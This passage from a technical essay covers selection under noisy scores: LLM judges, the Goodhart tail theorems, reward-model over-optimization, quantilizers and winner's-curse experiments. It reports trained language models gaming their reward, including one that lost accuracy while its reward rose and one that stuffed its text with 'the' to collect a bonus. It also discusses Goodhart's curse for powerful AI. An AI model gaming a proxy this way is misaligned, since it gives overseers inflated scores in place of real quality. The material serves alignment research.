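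The same noisy verdicts did little harm when Hou used them to train the model. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from accurate verdicts. Training averages over many answers, so random errors largely cancel, but a system that submits one answer has nothing to offset a wrong verdict on it.

The number of attempts also helps predict whether an accepted answer is right. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. On problems where two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were wrong. Where it took five to eight attempts because all the earlier ones had failed, 49% were wrong. A long search suggests that the problem is hard for the model, and therefore that an accepted answer is less likely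 to be right.

### Judges that score well but choose badly

Developers often check a language-model judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be very misleading. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

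Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for about 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the reference scores. But this doesn't help a system choose among four answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the judge's correlation with the reference scores fell to 0.27.

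The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, even if the judge's scores correlate well with quality across all prompts.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced the ties and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, though the test included some easy pairs. But comparing every pair among four answers did worse than scoring each answer separately when both methods had the same computing budget, so direct comparison is not a reliable fix. Adding deliberately bad answers to the data raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge any better at choosing between similar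 answers. In a smaller test of five judges, every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, but the best judge, GPT-5.2, still had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

### Stricter checking and similar proposals

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on those problems. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority vote raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

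Making the checks stricter can also fail to help. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, using a small language model to propose rules for scheduling factory jobs and for sending computing tasks from taxis to roadside equipment. For each of 100 cases per task, they compared 20 proposals from the model with 20 random ones. They filtered both sets at three levels of strictness, took the best surviving rule from each and tested it once on new data. Before collecting the main data, they predicted that stricter filtering would increase the model's advantage over random proposals. The advantage showed no clear change in scheduling and fell from 0.10 to 0.06 in the taxi task.

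The loosest and middle filters chose the same rule in all 100 scheduling cases and in 99 of the taxi cases. Chen, Zhang and Zhang attribute this to the similarity of the proposals. Within one session, either nearly all of the model's proposals met the constraints or nearly all failed, so the middle filter had few differences to act on. Hu and Tang's model leads to the same conclusion, because even an accurate choice gains little when s is small.

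A simpler reason also applies in scheduling, where the middle filter removed rules that would have lost anyway. The scoring system gave any rule that broke the constraints a score of minus one billion, so such a rule could win only if all the others broke them too. The strictest filter did change some choices. In the taxi task it usually made them worse, because it rejected rules that failed a worst-case test but would have worked on the new data.

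The taxi result is weak evidence about strictness in general. On a separate set of 310 test rules, the loosest filter rejected 34.8% and the strictest 36.1%, so they hardly differed in strictness. The model was also very small, with half a billion parameters.

Chen, Zhang and Zhang think that more varied proposals would help more than stricter checks. In scheduling, adding the random proposals to the model's own improved the chosen rule by 1.52 units, compared with about 0.1 from the strictest filter. They did this analysis after seeing the results, and adding random proposals brought no improvement in the taxi task. It also raised the number of candidates from 20 to 40, so some of the gain in scheduling may have come from having more proposals instead of more varied ones.

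## When stronger selection stops helping

In the ten-option example, a wider search always helps. The winner's true value averages 1.09 with ten options and 2.29 with 1,000, and that average keeps rising without limit, though more and more slowly. The overstatement grows just as fast, but it doesn't change which option to take. More generally, when true values and scores follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, the option with the highest score is still the best bet and will probably be worth a lot. Arbital credits this observation to the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant.

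That conclusion depends on the bell curve. With other kinds of error, the true value of the selected option can level off or fall as selection gets stronger.

### How the errors thin out

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa worked out when stronger selection stops helping in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). Let V be an option's true value, X an independent error, and U = V + X its score. The chooser accepts only options that score above a threshold k. Thomas and Kwa ask how E[V | U > k] changes as k rises. Raising k has much the same effect as taking the best of more and more options.

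Whether stronger selection keeps helping depends on the tails of the value V and the error X, or how quickly very large values of each become rare. If both follow a standard bell curve, a score of 4 made of 2 points of value and 2 of error is about 55 times as likely as one made entirely of error, so high scorers tend to have a lot of both. With heavy tails, one extreme term is more likely than two moderately large ones, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X.

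If V follows a standard bell curve, there is an exact formula for any independent error. The derivation of Tweedie's formula works equally well with the bell curve on the true values instead of the errors, and it then gives an average true value of −f′(u)/f(u) for options that score exactly u. Here f is the density of the scores. Averaging over all scores above k gives

E[V | U > k] = f(k) / P(U > k)

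The right-hand side is the rate at which scores thin out above k. With standard normal errors, this rate grows roughly as k/2, so expected true value keeps rising with k. If the errors have an exponential tail, the rate eventually becomes constant and expected true value levels off, at 1.41 for a two-sided exponential error with a standard deviation of 1. If the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x³, the rate is close to 3/k for high k, and expected true value falls back toward zero, the average for an option picked at random.

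The table shows this last case, using errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The true values are the same as in the ten-option example, and the error distribution differs only in shape.

| Threshold | Share of options above it | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors | Average true value of the same top share, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
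| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.99 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.022% | 0.31 | 2.66 |
| 20 | 0.0027% | 0.15 | 3.01 |

Mild selection works about equally well with either kind of error. With heavy-tailed errors, the best threshold is near 2.4. About 4% of options pass it, and they are worth about 1.39 on average. With these errors, accepting only one option in 37,000 gives a worse average than accepting half of them.

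El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same patterns when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exponential errors give a plateau, and power-law errors give a rise followed by a sharp fall to the unselected average. They also suggest a rule of thumb: if the score and the true value have correlation ρ, the share of options selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means selecting at least the top 14%. The rule is too cautious for the table above, where it would rule out selection altogether although taking the top 4% works best. In one of their own examples, where the true values also follow a power law, stronger selection starts to do harm only at about one option in four million.

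### The exact conditions

The formal results appear in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In both theorems V and X are independent and V has a finite mean. Selection becomes useless in the limit, so that E[V | U ≥ k] → E[V], if two conditions hold:

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

k^p · P(V > k) / P(X > k) → 0 as k → ∞, for some p > 1

In the first condition, X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors. The limit of 2 means that when their sum is very large, nearly all of it almost always comes from one of them, which could be either. Power laws and the lognormal distribution satisfy this condition. The second condition requires very high true values to be rarer than equally large errors by a factor that grows faster than k.

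The proof asks how an option can pass a very high threshold:

- It can have an ordinary true value and a huge error. A heavy tail is almost flat over short distances, so a somewhat better option has hardly any advantage. With a 1/x³ tail and a threshold of 1,000, an option worth 2 is only 0.6% more likely to pass than one worth 0. The options that pass this way have nearly the same average as all options.
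- It can have a very low true value and an even larger error, but this is too rare to matter.
- It can have a fairly high value and a fairly large error, which is much less likely than one huge error.
- It can pass on its true value alone. Such an option adds about k to the total, so its chance has to shrink by more than a factor of k relative to that of a huge error. The second condition guarantees this.

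In the opposite theorem, E[V | U > k] grows without limit if V has no upper bound and

P(X > x + 1) / P(X > x) → 0 as x → ∞

Bell-curve errors satisfy this condition, but exponential ones do not, because their ratio is constant. To prove the theorem, we compare the accepted options worth less than some level c with those worth more than c + 1. To be accepted, an option in the lower group needs an error at least one point larger than one in the upper group does. As the threshold rises, these larger errors become vanishingly rare relative to the smaller ones, so almost all accepted options are worth more than c. The few in the lower group cannot lower the average much, because selection favors the better options even among them. Since c can be any number, the average grows without limit.

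If true values have the heavier tail by a similar margin, the first theorem applies with V and X exchanged. Very high scores then come almost entirely from true value, so strong selection works very well.

Thomas and Kwa use "catastrophic" to mean that strong selection does no better than a random pick. They show in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* that it cannot do worse if value and error are independent. For any error x, an option passes the selection threshold k if its true value exceeds k − x, and the average of values above a cutoff is never below the overall average.

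Kwa and colleagues also simulated taking the best of N options, for N up to 65,536. In most cases, the standard deviation of the true values was twice that of the errors. With bell-curve errors, the winner's true value rose steadily as N grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, in five of six cases it peaked at an N of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. These are small numbers for a computer search, so the theorems can matter well before the limit.

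### When value and error are related

Assuming that errors are independent of true value is a strong assumption. Thomas and Kwa expect complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, which would link the size of the errors to true value. A link can also help selection, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

Without independence, light tails are not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard bell curve. Options worth between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors, here with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error at all. The score is right on average at every true value. An option worth more than 5 is certain to score above 5, but only one in 3.5 million is worth that much, while about 0.5% of options are ordinary ones with a large error. Options that score above 5 are therefore worth only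 about 0.36 on average. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a higher value still makes a high score more likely among the ordinary options, so the accepted ones crowd toward 1.)

Selection can also do worse than chance when the error depends on the true value, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, where the harmful actions had the noisiest estimates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its upper tail is heavier for worse options. They prove that as selection gets stronger, the highest scores come from worse and worse options, and the expected true value falls toward minus infinity.

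### Noise and unfamiliar territory

These results all fall under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four effects, two of which require only selection.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise, which is the optimizer's curse under another name. It occurs whenever the score is imperfect.

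Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the link between score and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. The score may rest on a simplified model, such as a straight line fitted where the true curve was nearly straight. Or the link may change past some point, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The dose example from Bastani and colleagues, in which the benefit vanished near the maximum dose, is a case of extremal Goodhart.

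The two effects need different remedies. Measuring the winner again exposes noise, but when the options are unfamiliar, the chooser has to check directly whether the winner meets the goal. Thomas and Kwa's theorem shows that independent noise alone can remove the whole benefit of selection, although many people regard regressional Goodhart as the harmless effect because a higher score is always better in the bell-curve case.

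### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Suppose people try to give a powerful AI their values, but it ends up with a slightly different measure, U. A search for very high U will tend to find places where U exceeds true value, even if U is right on average and nothing in the system is hostile. A more capable system searches more widely and so finds smaller flaws in U.

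One proposed remedy is to have the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate and avoid actions whose value is in doubt. According to Arbital, this moves the problem to the definition of what U is meant to estimate. As the AI learns more, it becomes less uncertain about that formal target and less cautious, but any gap between the target and what people want remains.

This form of the argument leaves open when the curse applies. Arbital acknowledges that the exact conditions "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and gives Garrabrant's bell curve as a case where the curse seems not to apply. The tail theorems give conditions for error that is independent of true value, but the flaws Yudkowsky has in mind are mostly mistakes in defining a goal, and there is little reason to expect those to be independent.

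### What the measure leaves out

A measure can be free of noise and still do harm because it omits something. The philosopher Sven Neth examines this case in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), building on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a state of the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. Raising any feature uses more of a limited budget. The proxy counts only some of the features.

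Every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest level in the state with the highest proxy score. Otherwise, one could reduce an omitted feature and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts, which would raise the score.

Neth's example has two features, x and y. The true value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes x alone ends up with x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts from (3, 3), worth 6, although the total first rises to nearly 6.6 while the unused budget goes to x, and falls only once x grows at the expense of y. For someone who starts from (2, 2), worth 4, the same end point is a small gain.

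Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived harm from a condition they called compactness. Under this condition, roughly, no feature can keep changing forever without either breaking the budget or pushing true value below any given level. Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because the example satisfies it even with the start at (2, 2), where maximizing the proxy helps. Neth also considers it too strong, because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail under those measures too.

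Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best state has some omitted feature above its lowest level. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best result. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is now above its lowest level and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) satisfies both conditions, while the start at (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

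Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is the premise that the state the proxy leads to is worse than the present one. But people can often judge directly whether it holds. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether it would accept any number of papers if none of them had any significance. Neth also stresses that the argument concerns only the end of the process. It doesn't establish how quickly the process gets there, so optimizing a proxy modestly may do only good.

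### Over-optimized reward models

Developers often train language models against a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when that training goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its output, and optimized language models against the proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes their finding that the gold score first rose in proportion to √K and then declined. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's responses have moved from the original model's.

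Simple selection would produce the square root. When N is large, taking the best of N responses gives a K of about log N − 1, and the highest of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so that distance grows roughly in proportion to the square root of K.

Aouad and colleagues add the effect of limited data. If the proxy learns from M comparisons between responses, and gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

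σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed that of the best relevant response among them. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimization cannot raise this ceiling, and more data raise it very slowly. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the ceiling by only about 1.4. A law of this form closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law gives the point where gains must stop but does not establish whether they then decline.

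Recent training runs do show a decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy written grading criteria, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on held-out test questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge is imperfect too, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points.

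Quality does not always rise before it falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions gained reward between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33%. After full training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. But not every flaw in a proxy causes a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly.

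Kwa and colleagues attribute these over-optimization failures to dependence between a reward model's errors and the quality of the response, since features that wrongly raise a response's score may also make the response worse. Heavy-tailed errors do not seem to be the cause, because scores from the two open reward models they examined mostly looked like a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors.

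However, heavy-tailed errors would defeat the penalty on K that developers usually add to keep a model close to its original behavior. With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, a model could raise its average error by about 1.5 at a K of only 0.014, by producing a response with an error above 1,000 once in a thousand times. With bell-curve errors, the same increase requires a K of at least 1.1. Kwa and colleagues produced such a failure by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward. Despite the penalty, the trained model wrote text crowded with that word and reached scores above a billion.

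### Drawing from the top fraction

If too much selection does harm, one response is to limit it in advance. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict the point where more optimization starts to do harm, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Yang and colleagues found that point during training, but only because they had a better judge than the one they were optimizing against. Neth suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, which also requires a way to detect when they do.

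Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit that requires no such knowledge, in a 2016 paper on what Taylor called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the idea with a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal does not penalize causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution D of actions that people already trust, such as those a human would take. It ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities proportional to those in D. When q is 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

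Its guarantee takes two lines to derive. The top fraction has total probability q under D, so restricting the draw to it multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. All other actions drop to zero (an action on the boundary counts in part). If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the cost of an action, which can be any harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

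expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under D

If a trusted person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000. The bound covers harms nobody has thought of and holds for any error in the score, whether or not the error is heavy-tailed or independent. The risk reaches the bound when all the harmful actions score in the top 1%. Taking the best of N draws from D has a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/q, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws.

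The same inequality limits the benefit. If only one action in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it on each try. The bound also doesn't determine which q is best. In the heavy-tailed table, drawing from the top 4% gives about 1.39 and drawing from the top 0.5% gives 0.99, but choosing between them requires knowing the errors.

The bound also covers only one draw. An agent that takes ten steps, each drawn from the top tenth, can make a harmful sequence of steps up to ten billion times as likely as it was under D, even if every step looks normal. Drawing whole plans instead of steps avoids this, but then people need a distribution of whole plans that they trust.

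If the expected cost under D is high or unknown, a bound that is a multiple of it gives no reassurance. This is a particular concern when the options come from a proposer that searches for approval, because those options have already been selected.

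## When someone else decides which option you get

In an auction, a takeover or a consultation, what you get depends partly on someone else's decision. If they know something you don't, the outcome is evidence about what they know. A bidder wins because every rival bid less, a buyer gets a company because its owner preferred the money, and a client hears about a product because an adviser picked it.

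### Winning an auction

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. Drilling rights are the usual example, because a tract holds the same oil whoever pumps it. Suppose each bidder has a private estimate, called a signal, whose error is equally likely to be anything from −ε to ε. Suppose also that no value is more likely than any other beforehand (a flat prior). A bidder who knows only that their signal is x should expect the item to be worth x.

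That changes if x is the highest of n signals. Let e be the error in x, and let u = (e + ε)/2ε, which rescales the error to run from 0 to 1. A rival's signal is below x with probability u, so all n − 1 rivals' signals are below it with probability u^(n−1). Large positive errors therefore count for more than they did before, and the average of u rises from one half to

∫ u · u^(n−1) du / ∫ u^(n−1) du = n/(n + 1)

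Converting u back to e gives

E[e | x is the highest signal] = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The bidder should subtract this amount from the signal. It is ε/3 with two bidders and 9ε/11, or about 0.82ε, with ten. The number of rivals matters here, unlike in the shrinkage formula, because their unseen signals are evidence about the same value.

Bidders have to make the correction before they know whether they have won. A losing bid costs nothing, so they can reason as if they will win. If everyone bids by the same rule, the winner is the bidder with the highest signal.

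Someone who bid exactly the corrected value would make no profit on average, so it pays to bid less. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, give the equilibrium bid, the one from which no bidder gains by departing if the others use the same rule. When the winner pays their own bid and the signal is well inside the range of possible values, it is very close to x − ε. For a signal of $200 million and an ε of $30 million, the figures in millions are:

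| Bidders | Expected value if the signal is the highest | Equilibrium bid | Winner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 170 | 20 |
| 4 | 182 | 170 | 12 |
| 7 | 177.5 | 170 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 175.5 | 170 | 5.5 |

More competition is normally a reason to bid higher, but here it also makes the winner's signal less trustworthy, and the two effects cancel.

In some auctions, the correct bid is higher than the naive one. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses an auction with two bidders whose signals, x and y, each lie between 1 and 4. The item is worth x + y, and the winner pays the loser's bid. Since y averages 2.5, a bidder who ignores what winning implies about y bids x + 2.5, but the equilibrium bid is 2x. The naive bid is therefore too high by 1 at a signal of 1.5 (4 instead of 3) and too low by 1 at a signal of 3.5 (6 instead of 7). Because the winner pays the rival's bid,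 a small change in a bidder's own bid matters only when the two bids are nearly equal. In equilibrium, that happens when y is close to x, so the item is worth about 2x.

### The evidence from oil leases

Capen, Clapp and Campbell made essentially the same argument about oil companies, but with lognormal rather than uniform errors. Capen told AAPG Explorer that their simulations reasonably projected how many leases the company would buy and how much it would spend. They warned in their article that anyone who bids what a parcel seems to be worth will "in the long run, be taken for a cleaning."

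In one Alaskan lease sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*. The winners could have bid a third less and still won four out of five of the leases. They paid much more than they needed to, but not necessarily more than the oil was worth.

Profits are better evidence, though still ambiguous. Kagel and Levin cite Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, who found that early offshore leases lost money on average when seven or more companies had bid. Those companies may have ignored what winning revealed. But most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies may instead have corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more. Kagel and Levin also mention the possibility that oil companies had a motive to complain about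 the winner's curse, because complaining might persuade their rivals to bid less.

### Auctions in the laboratory

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson avoided these problems in 1983 by auctioning items whose value they knew. MBA students at Boston University bid on jars of coins or paper clips, and each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Thaler recommends the exercise to teachers, who can expect to make money and find out which student has the most optimistic estimate.

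A few wildly high bids strongly influenced the averages, and the students got no feedback between auctions. Kagel and Levin's own experiments dealt with both problems. They told participants the size of ε and, after each auction, showed them all the bids and signals and the true value. Inexperienced bidders still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. In 82% of the auctions, the highest bid exceeded the corrected value, and 40% of the participants went bankrupt.

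Experience helped only in the smaller groups. Participants who had already taken part in at least one such experiment made $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four but lost $0.54 in groups of six or seven. They bid higher against more rivals, although they needed to make a larger correction.

Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that participants could not lose more than their starting cash, which might make reckless bidding rational. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all participants had enough cash that overbidding was not in their interest, and that the incentive to overbid would be weakest in large groups, where overbidding was worst. Barry Lind and Charles Plott found similar results when participants had to work off losses by photocopying and running errands.

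### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

The takeover problem, which Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985, has only one bidder. A company is worth v to its owner, and v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows v. The company would be worth 1.5v under the buyer's management. The buyer makes one offer, b, and the owner accepts if v is no more than b.

Before any offer, the company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer on average, so an offer of 60 seems to benefit both. But the owner accepts 60 only if v is between 0 and 60. In those cases v averages 30, and the company is worth 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. For any offer up to 100,

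E[1.5v | v ≤ b] = 1.5 · b/2 = 0.75b

The buyer therefore loses, on average, a quarter of the amount of an accepted offer. The owner accepts with probability b/100, so the buyer's expected profit is −b²/400. The best offer is zero, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner. A positive offer would make money on average only if the company were worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner.

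In most studies of this problem, people offer between 50 and 75. When asked why, they typically say that the company is worth 75 to them on average, so an offer of 65 leaves both sides with a good profit.

### Is the mistake about other people?

One possible explanation is that people don't think hard enough about what others know. In Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's theory of cursed equilibrium, people correctly predict how often others will take each action but ignore how those actions depend on private information. A fully "cursed" buyer knows that the owner accepts an offer of b with probability b/100, but expects the company to be worth 75 whether or not the owner accepts. The buyer then maximizes (75 − b) · b/100 by offering 37.5.

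Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested such explanations by removing the owner, so that participants had no other person to misjudge. Participants saw 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, which a computer then shuffled and turned face down. They made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Otherwise they paid and received nothing. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the takeover problem.

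The mistake persisted. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks, and only 8 to 40% of bids were zero. These averages are close to 37.5, but they partly reflect a mix of zeros and much higher bids. In the group with the most zeros, the other bids averaged about 49.

People might avoid bidding zero because it is boring, so Charness and Levin ran a version with values from 20 to 119, in which the best bid is 40 and earns a small profit. Between 83% and 88% of bids were higher than 40.

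Another version had only two values, 0 and 99, each on half the cards. The only sensible bids are 0, which breaks even, and 99, which gains 49.5 or loses 99 with equal probability. Cursed equilibrium predicts a bid of zero even if we treat the computer as an owner. Level-k thinking, in which people respond to opponents they imagine as less sophisticated, also predicts zero if the lowest-level opponent accepts at random. Participants rarely chose bids between the two values, but they bid zero only 30 to 59% of the time.

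The people who bid 99 in the card game might simply have enjoyed the gamble. To check, Charness and Levin offered 86 other people the same choices as plain lotteries, with the gains, losses and probabilities written out. About 80% chose the lottery that corresponded to the best bid. Some people do seem to like the risk, but many of those who bid 99 would probably have turned down the same gamble if they had recognized it.

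Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble reasoning about a future event and what it would reveal. Eyster and Rabin reply that their theory can also describe people who don't look for such connections at all. That looser version fits the first card game better, but nobody has specified exactly what it predicts when there is only one player.

### Why thinking ahead is difficult

Economists call this difficulty a failure of contingent thinking, and *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews the experiments on it. The difficulty might come from the amount of calculation, since the buyer has to consider several possible values, or from the uncertainty. *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) separated the two.

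One group of participants made an offer for a single company that was equally likely to be worth, for example, 20 or 120 to the seller. Another group made one offer to two companies, one worth 20 and the other 120. As before, each company was worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. An offer of 20 to the two companies buys only the cheaper one, for a profit of 10. An offer of 120 buys both, losing 90 on the cheaper one and gaining 60 on the other. The single-company version requires the same arithmetic, and the researchers doubled its payoffs so that both versions paid the same on average.

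Only 19.5% of people facing one uncertain company consistently made the best offers, compared with 41.5% of those facing two certain ones. This required bidding low in one set of problems and switching to the higher offer in a second set, where it was better. Allowing for people's taste for risk hardly changed the difference. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also tested people who knew the value of a single company, and estimated that uncertainty itself accounts for about half of the overall difficulty. When participants wrote advice for others, those in the two-company version were much more likely to mention all four outcomes, so uncertainty may make people less likely to go through the cases at all.

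Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa ran an experiment in which participants' choice mattered in only one situation. When participants knew they were in that situation, about 70% eventually chose correctly. When they didn't know, only about 20% did, although the same choice could not hurt them in any other situation. A later paper by Esponda and Vespa, *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that people choose differently when the problem directs their attention to the cases where their choice matters. This effect accounts for a large part of several well-known anomalies, including overbidding in auctions. A practical remedy is to ask, before making an offer, "If they accept this, what will I have learned?"

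### Language models as bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, put five language models through similar auctions. In common-value auctions where the winner paid their own bid, GPT-4o lost more as the number of bidders rose:

| Bidders | Winner's average profit | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% |
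| 5 | −4.40 | 6% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% |

This looks like the human mistake, but it could also come from a simpler one. True values lay between 20 and 29, while signals could be off by as much as 20 in either direction. If values averaged 24.5, as expected, a loss of 5.55 means the winning bids averaged about 30, more than the item could be worth. GPT-4o was evidently not making full use of the stated range, so the losses don't measure how well it accounts for what winning implies about the item's value.

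GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, provides a better comparison. When bidders knew what the item was worth to them, its sealed bids differed from the theoretical benchmark by at most 1.4%. In common-value auctions, they differed by 15% when the winner paid the second-highest bid and by 30% when the winner paid their own. But each common-value figure comes from only 30 observations, and both models are much less capable than the best current ones.

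### Advisers who share the client's aims, and those who do not

An adviser may be a doctor, a broker or an AI system that proposes actions. The value of a recommendation depends on the adviser's information and goals.

Suppose a client has to choose one of ten investment funds that look alike. The funds' returns before fees and their fees are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $1,000. An adviser knows both amounts for every fund, but the client knows neither. If the client picks a fund at random, they can expect the average return after fees.

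If the adviser wants what the client wants, the adviser ranks the funds by return minus fee. This difference has a standard deviation of $1,414, and the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The recommended fund is therefore worth about $2,180 more than a random one.

Now suppose the adviser collects the fees and cares twice as much about a dollar of fees as about a dollar of the client's return. The recommended fund has a return about $690 above average and a fee about $1,380 above average. The client ends up about $690 worse off than with a random pick, even though the adviser gave some weight to the client's return. If the adviser weighted fees and returns equally, the extra fee would cancel the extra return, and the recommendation would be worth nothing to the client.

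One formula covers all these cases:

E[client's value | recommended] = 1.54 · ρ · s

Here the client's value is measured from the average, s is its standard deviation, and ρ is its correlation with the score the adviser uses to rank the funds. ρ is positive when the adviser shares the client's aims, negative when their aims differ enough, and closer to zero the less the adviser knows. An adviser who shares the client's aims but whose estimates contain as much noise as real variation adds about $1,540 instead of $2,180. When their aims conflict, a better-informed adviser does the client more harm. The owner in the takeover problem is an extreme case, because they know exactly what the company is worth to them and accept only a price at least that high.

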